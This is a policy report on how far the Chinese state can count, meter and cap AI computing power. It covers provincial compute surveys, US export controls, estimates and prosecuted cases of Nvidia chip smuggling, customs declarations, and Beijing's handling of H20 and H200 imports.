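# What the Chinese government knows about AI computing power at home and abroad, and whether it could limit it

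## What it means for a state to see, meter or cap AI compute

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Chinese developers get it by importing chips legally, buying chips smuggled past US export controls, buying domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend, and renting machines in other countries. To keep a promise to limit AI training, Beijing would need to know where the relevant chips are.

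Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement, as reported, limits training. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to produce some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate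 to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the talks as a negotiation over such constraints. If Beijing agreed to the kind of constraints McGuire wants, it would have to check on its own companies, starting with the hardware.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Analysts usually compare accelerators by converting them into "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. One accelerator is of little use for a large model, so developers connect thousands of them with fast networking into a cluster, housed in a data centre. A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that produces a model. The run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The same kind of chip can then run the model for customers, which is called inference.

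*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. It also describes a US executive order of October 2023 that required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An H100 has a theoretical peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that rate, the 20,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in a little under five months.

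Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can monitor and control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Chips are also quantifiable, since anyone with access can count them and look up their speed. Finally, only a few suppliers can make them. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. Once a paper is on the internet, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

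The last of the four properties, a concentrated supply chain, is less useful to Beijing than to Washington. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies (two South Korean, one American) make the high-bandwidth memory. China controls none of these companies, so it has to count foreign chips further down the chain, at the border or in the data centre.

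### Five kinds of knowledge

To say that a government "knows about" its country's compute can mean at least five things.

| Kind of knowledge | The question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| National total | How many chips of each type are there? | Import and production figures |
| Location | Which buildings are they in? | Building permits, power connections, satellite images |
| Owner | Which company holds them? | Sales contracts, company accounts |
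| User | Who is running jobs on them? | Cloud customers' accounts and bills |
| Workload | Are the jobs training, inference or something else? | Job logs, inspections, re-runs of declared work |

A government can have some of these without the others. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that counts chips from public sources. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it traced only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total, to a known facility. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. A government ought to do better, because it can read permits and send inspectors, and Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. It would still have trouble with small sites, because satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (some 10,000 H100-equivalents) but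 may miss smaller ones.

When someone rents computing power, the chips' owner and user are different. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A complete register of chips in China would omit these chips, even though Chinese developers use them.

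An observer who knows who is using computing power can partly infer what it is being used for. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses for billing, and Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that these data are enough to classify roughly what the customer is doing. A customer who uses thousands of chips continuously for three months, for example, is probably training a model. They also warn that studies of such methods may not apply to frontier AI in a working data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly write that inspectors can confirm the number and type of chips in a building by visiting it, but would need a more laborious method to show that the chips are not doing a large training run, such as re-running part of the declared work to see whether the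 results match.

### Counting, metering and capping

The operations that go into a training run are a product of four numbers:

operations = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time

A count, which records the stock of chips on one day, supplies the first two. Metering, which means measuring what identified users do with the chips over time, supplies the other two for each user. A cap is an enforced upper limit, so it needs both a reading to compare with the limit and someone with the power to stop a company that exceeds it.

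Shanghai's 2025 survey of computing power, part of a national one, counted capacity in detail but did not meter or cap its use. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) required telecom operators, cloud companies and owners of computing facilities to report their position at midnight on 31 March 2025. The items included investment, computing capacity, the number of chips, the share of them made in China, the number of standard racks and the proportion of green electricity. Companies could not normally change a figure once they had submitted it. There was no item for the customer or the job. The stated purpose was to improve the layout of computing facilities and match supply with demand, and the notice set no limit on what anyone could do with the chips.

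If a company had reported 20,000 H100s in such a survey, the city would have known, on the assumptions above, that the company could complete at most two runs of 10^26 operations on those chips in the following year. The city could not have told from the survey how many such runs the company completed, because a company that used the same chips all year to answer chatbot queries would have given the same answers.

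What a government needs to know depends on what it wants to cap. To limit how many chips a company may hold, it needs to know how many chips there are and who owns them. A good survey might nearly be enough for that, as long as companies do not get around the limit by renting chips or spreading them among affiliates. To limit the size of a training run, the government also needs to know who is using the chips and what they are running, which a one-day survey does not show.

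### US export controls, and why sellers hide chips

A count also depends on owners being willing to declare what they have, and US export controls give many of them a reason not to. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended them to more chips. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US required a licence for them too in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

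The fourth step partly relaxed the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, officials decide case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, rather than presuming refusal. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, the buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. Officials still presume refusal for more powerful chips.

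The next controls covered compute rented abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips they know will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies "significant" compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving such companies must also identify their end users. American officials are thus asking for information about Chinese users, the fourth kind of knowledge in the table, at sites where Beijing has no inspectors.

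All of this is US law, and a person who diverts a restricted chip to China may go to prison in the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reported that buying, selling and repairing Nvidia's processors is not illegal in China, and Epoch AI describes resale in the same terms. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* adds the condition that the traders have paid the proper taxes. These descriptions come from journalists and analysts rather than a Chinese court, but sellers' behaviour fits them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported 132 domestic listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

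"Smuggled" here means smuggled under American law. The trade may also break Chinese law if someone lies to Chinese customs or evades tax. CNAS found that smugglers use overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. They do this to get past American controls, but the false labels mislead Chinese officials too. BNN Bloomberg's sources in the trade did not want scrutiny from either the American or the Chinese government.

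Smuggling matters for any scheme that relies on paperwork. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that everyone with a cluster above a set size declare it to their domestic authorities. It offers some reassurance that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels. This is less reassuring in China, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025.

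### The Chinese bodies that hold a part of the picture

No single Chinese agency has the job of knowing all five things. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, helps decide where large data centres go. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and industry, and has run its own compute surveys. For the 2024 round, computing centres above 100 standard racks had to register online, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). A standard rack is a planning unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for just under 200 H100s. On paper, at least, MIIT's register covers sites as small as about a fortieth of the size that foreign observers can reliably detect by satellite.

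Beijing set up the National Data Administration (NDA) under the NDRC in 2023, and it was to take over many responsibilities from the internet regulator, according to The Star's *China launches new data agency* (2023). The NDA's 2026 work plan includes speeding up a nationwide computing network, according to Cheng's *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (2026). The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), deals with models and online services more than with machines. Companies that offer generative AI to the public file with the CAC, so it is closer to users and workloads than the planners are. The agencies' roles overlap, however. MIIT issued the national *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* jointly with the central cyberspace office, the education ministry, the health commission, the central bank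 and the commission that supervises state-owned companies.

Customs officers see chips once, at the border, and know only what the importer declares unless they open the box. The security services (the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police) can question people and search premises, but what they know about chips is not public. Provincial governments, including Shanghai's, collect much of the information. The NDRC, MIIT and NDA jointly ordered the 2025 survey, and local planning, industry and data departments carried it out.

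That survey shows that the agencies can cooperate on a count, but China has less in place for assessing the risks of the models themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight bodies with a stake in frontier AI, including the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the army, and finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate its risks.

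## How much AI compute Chinese firms have and how it reached them

By early 2026 Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk added up the chips that had reached Chinese users by each route. Another of its writers, working separately, estimated how much computing Chinese models need and also got about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

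| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents are in China, where officials could send an inspector. The rest are in foreign data centres.

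Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, so their accounts give a good idea of legal sales. Chinese chipmakers' reports help in estimating the domestic total, and Huawei accounts for about three quarters of it. However, ChinaTalk is unsure whether Chinese chips deliver their rated speed. No company accounts cover smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's highest estimate for them is seven times its lowest.

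### Legal imports and stockpiling

Before the H20, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which it had also designed to comply with US controls. They calculate about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted those chips too. Chinese customers then bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

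The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. A count in H100-equivalents is therefore a better basis for limiting training than for limiting all use of AI.

Because a new export control stops sales but does not remove chips already in China, companies that expect one have a reason to stockpile. Something similar happened in Malaysia in early 2025, when purchases sped up ahead of a planned US rule on chip exports, according to Tom's Hardware. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the March 2024 figure. In the first four months of 2025, Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's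 *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Some of that hardware may have been for Malaysian data centres and some for China. Either way, when companies rush to buy, a year's imports are a poor guide to how many chips are running that year.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. That would be about a third of all the compute in China.

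Epoch AI first compiled a database of alleged chip diversions in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The twelve cases, the smallest of which involves a college student with six chips, add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine tenths of the H100-equivalent total: the case against employees of the American server maker Supermicro (141,000) and the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000).

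Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduced the total. It assumed that the reports were about 80 percent accurate and used separate ranges for the two big cases. The range for Megaspeed is zero to 50,000 chips.

Epoch AI then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that journalists and investigators have detected about 25 percent of the diverted chips, based on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also trace that smuggler's earlier shipments. The scaled-up estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

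The estimated total depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. In a simplified calculation, a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents at a 25 percent detection rate implies that about 130,000 from the known cases reached China, after the discounts.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if 130,000 from known cases arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
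|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

With the discounted figure, smuggled chips would make up about half of the compute in China at a 10 percent detection rate, and about a tenth at 80 percent.

Epoch AI also estimated the same quantity by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspaper reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It generally assumed that each seller sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers with sales of 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of both ranges for 2024, would sell 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for companies that arrange smuggling without a broker, since it thinks brokers handle about 82 percent of the trade. Its estimate for the two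 years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's final figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The median, 660,000, is still closer to the sellers' side because both simulations have long upper tails, and averaging them pulls the median up. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, a difference equal to about 65 clusters of 20,000 H100s.

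### Other estimates and newer data

The other two public estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, and all three rely on CNAS's work. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors and their sales. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors, all three estimates are inaccurate.

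The CNAS figure for 2024 and the ChinaTalk figure for 2025 add up to about 378,000 smuggled chips, compared with Epoch AI's 466,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at 452,000 compared with 663,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and one B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk assumes a higher share of older chips. It raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, in response to the charges prosecutors announced in the Supermicro case.

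CNAS also looked at how many chips sellers advertised online. Listings that gave a number averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. From this, CNAS estimated that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers can easily advertise the same chips, so some may have been counted twice.

Trade statistics can be used to check for smuggling without counting vendors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In September 2026 Epoch AI judged this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. If smuggling explains the gap, Chinese customs officers recorded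 servers that were missing from Malaysia's export figures.

In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including domestic chips. ChinaTalk's figures put the share inside the country at about 9 percent. The two analyses cover different periods, but neither suggests that the total for China is far off. They are less useful for judging how much of that total was smuggled.

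### How smugglers move the chips

The most detailed account of the route comes from prosecutors in the Supermicro case. In March 2026 they charged Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan and a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers and pose as the final user. The servers often went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

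The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. They also exchanged encrypted messages with brokers about delivery addresses in China. If that is true, the brokers know where at least some of the chips went.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and said its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

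The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 after an American investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the money came from China. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having arrived. Prosecutors also charged two other men, who had not been convicted when the case was announced. One of them allegedly had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", before the chips left American warehouses described as generic computer parts.

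Other cases became public too late to be included in Epoch AI's April estimate. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker for illegal exports. With the usual eight chips per server, the case involves about 1,040 chips.

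In October US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One order was for 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and at that price $300 million would buy just over 1,000. If the charges are true, these servers were part of the smuggling that had not been detected when Epoch AI made its estimate.

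Smuggling routes change as governments respond. Malaysia has required permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). In a March 2026 case, three defendants allegedly tried to send chips through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*.

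Nvidia used to play down chip smuggling, and Tom's Hardware quoted its claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and said it had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The scale of the smuggling is still an open question.

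### Large deals and small ones

Inside China, traders sell the chips openly or semi-openly on a grey market, although the maker is not allowed to sell them there. Hundreds of traders and data centre suppliers find one another through social media groups, according to the Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Sellers advertise H100s, H200s and B200s on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and on the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu.

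Some of the sellers are very large. The policy analyst Gregory Allen testified to a US House committee that journalists had interviewed eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, and that each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of the about $1 billion in chips that the Financial Times traced between April and July 2025.

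Many other sales are small. Reporters in 2024 met sellers who moved a few dozen chips a month, and one vendor told them that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total.

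Large deals are probably overrepresented among the known cases, because they attract attention. For example, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the size of the order led Nvidia to carry out an on-site inspection. The size of a cluster also can't be inferred from the size of a sale, because a big reseller can split a shipment among many customers, and a developer can build one cluster from several sellers' stock.

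Whether the chips came in large or small orders affects how easily a Chinese official could find them. Even if every chip in Epoch AI's database arrived, known cases would not account for about 380,000 of the H100-equivalents in its median estimate. If these were all H100s, they could fill 38 clusters of 10,000, each using enough electricity to stand out. They could also have come in about 1,500 orders of 250, each just large enough to reach the threshold for registering with MIIT if the buyer kept the chips together. Orders of a few dozen would fall below that threshold. The data do not show which pattern is more likely. An official who wanted only to limit the largest training runs could ignore most of the small orders, unless someone was pooling the chips.

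## Customs checks and official guidance on buying Nvidia chips

Every foreign chip in a mainland data centre has crossed the border, so customs records are an obvious place for Beijing to look for them. Under the General Administration of Customs' *中华人民共和国海关进出口货物申报管理规定* (2025), an importer must file an electronic declaration for each shipment, and both the importer and any broker who files for it must first register with customs.

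### What an import declaration records

The customs agency's guide to the form, *中华人民共和国海关进出口货物报关单填制规范* (2019), has 49 numbered entries. A few of them matter for AI chips.

| Entry | What the importer writes | What officials learn about a shipment of AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Name and 18-digit company code | Who first held the servers in China |
| Final user | The company that will use the goods, if known | The owner, unless a trader imported them for resale |
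| Tariff code | Ten digits | The kind of machine |
| Name, specification and model | Enough detail to classify, value and license the goods | The server's model, and perhaps the chip's |
| Quantity and price | Units, unit price and total | The number of servers, and a clue to the chips inside |
| Origin | Where the goods were made | Often where the server was assembled |
| Destination | The county where the goods will be used or delivered | A rough location |

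The customs declaration form has a line for the model, and the description must match the contract and the invoice. For loose H200 cards, an honest importer should give the card's name. When the cards are inside a server, the importer declares the server, whose model number may not identify the accelerators. Importers of certified vehicles must also give each vehicle's identification and engine numbers, so officials could in principle track a single car. The 2019 guide has no equivalent requirement for servers or chips, although it refers importers to a separate catalogue of details for each type of goods.

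The tariff code is even less specific. According to the tariff-lookup site HSCIQ, one Chinese code covers "high-performance digital computers" presented as systems, meaning machines above 8 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). An eight-chip H100 server and an H200 server are both far above that threshold, so officials could not use this code to tell them apart.

Unit price is a better clue, because an official could probably use it to tell an H200 server from one with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips even if both importers had written only "server". AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, traders in mainland China were offering an eight-card H200 server for more than 6 million yuan and Blackwell servers for more than 20 million. This works only if importers declare honest prices, and the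 13 percent value-added tax on high-performance computers gives some of them a reason to understate theirs.

Importers can also file in two steps, starting with a summary declaration that requires little detail. According to the official list of items for this declaration, importers need to give only six digits of the tariff code and can estimate the total price. They must also give a licence number for goods under import restrictions, so if Beijing formally restricted AI chip imports, honest importers would have to identify the chips at this first step.

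### Hong Kong and false declarations

Hong Kong has its own customs territory, so a server that moves from there to Shenzhen counts as an import. If the server only changes ships in Hong Kong, the importer still declares the country it was originally shipped from, along with the last foreign port. If a Hong Kong trader buys and resells the server, the importer declares Hong Kong as the place of shipment and the trader as the overseas seller. The form then doesn't show any earlier sales, for example in Singapore or Malaysia. The origin entry doesn't show them either, since a server built in Taiwan has a Taiwanese origin no matter who has owned it since.

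Smugglers can also lie on the customs form. Some have labelled servers as tea or toys, which anyone who opens the box will notice. An importer who declared a B300 server as a server with weaker chips would be harder to catch, because the tariff code and tax rate could well be the same and a forged invoice would support the false price. An officer would have to look inside the machine, and might not be able to rely on the labels, since the defendants in the American cases had allegedly changed those too.

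Until autumn 2025, importers had little reason to mislead Chinese customs. Officers had done little to stop chips as long as the importer paid the duties, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Some importers may therefore have declared their servers more or less accurately in China after someone else had lied about them to the Americans. That would help explain why China recorded so many more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending there.

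### From the H20 to the port inspections

Beijing first discouraged purchases of chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators, including the CAC, had warned technology companies against buying the H20 and asked them to justify choosing it over a Chinese chip (recalled in Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025, *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*). The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* reports that Beijing in effect blocked H20 sales from around that month.

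In mid-September the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had designed for China. Several companies had said they would order tens of thousands of the cards, and Nvidia's server suppliers were already helping them test it. Wu and colleagues report that, after receiving the CAC's instruction, the companies told those suppliers to stop work.

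Accounts differ on how far the order went. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips, then deleted the word, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), which cites Bloomberg's own sources, described an order about the RTX Pro 6000D. In October, however, the Financial Times again wrote that the CAC had told companies to end orders for all Nvidia products. The narrower account, in which the order covered the RTX Pro 6000D, has better support. It would also mean that the companies gave up less by obeying, because demand for that card was lukewarm and some big firms had already decided not to order it, according to The Standard.

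The port inspections followed within weeks. By early October 2025, customs had sent teams of officers to major ports to check semiconductor shipments, in coordination with the CAC. Financial Times sources said the officers started with the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure companies were following the guidance. One source said customs had since widened the checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch those smuggled past US controls. Two said some officials were also examining whether companies had made false declarations in the past. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report.

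The only target named in that report is Tower Research, an American trading firm that Chinese authorities investigated for allegedly smuggling hardware, including advanced chips. The newspaper did not report how many chips customs had seized or whether anyone had paid a fine, and Chinese customs did not respond to its questions. Almost nothing else about seizures or penalties inside China appears to be public. American prosecutors, by contrast, have published quantities, prices and routes for several cases.

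### The H200 decisions

The H200 was a harder test, because Chinese companies badly wanted it. It is about six times as powerful as the H20 and better than Chinese chips for training large models. After Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million at about $27,000 each, though Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

In early January 2026, Chinese officials asked some companies to pause their orders for Nvidia's H200 chip, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). That week, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters that purchase orders would imply Beijing's approval, and that Nvidia had "fired up" its supply chain. A week later, customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip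 unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter described this to Reuters as "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was permanent. Suppliers of H200 parts paused production after customs stopped shipments, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters.

By the end of January, Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and other companies were waiting for approval, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*. But in May, Nvidia's chief financial officer said the company had earned nothing from H200 sales in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

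In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total under discussion was below 200,000, less than half the number Beijing had reportedly approved for three companies in January. The H200s were for training, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

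Deliveries began that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, although Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland and told them they could ship them to Hong Kong. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne, whose sources described them as awaiting shipment to the mainland. Since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, moving all of them to the mainland would increase the compute there by about a third.

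American licensing was no longer the main obstacle. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Records released by a House committee list the chips as approved but not shipped.

With the H200 mostly stuck in Hong Kong, companies turned to a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500 workstation card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of their orders, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards if that applied to every order. A later report,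 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, implies only about 60,000. An order also doesn't guarantee that the cards will be allowed into China, as companies that had planned to buy the RTX Pro 6000D found out.

### What customs can find

These events are good evidence that Beijing can stop a named product from arriving through normal channels. Customs only had to tell the brokers that it would not accept the H200, and suppliers stopped making parts for it within days. The buyers were a few large companies that depend on the government's goodwill, and they had no reason to disguise a purchase that both governments might soon allow.

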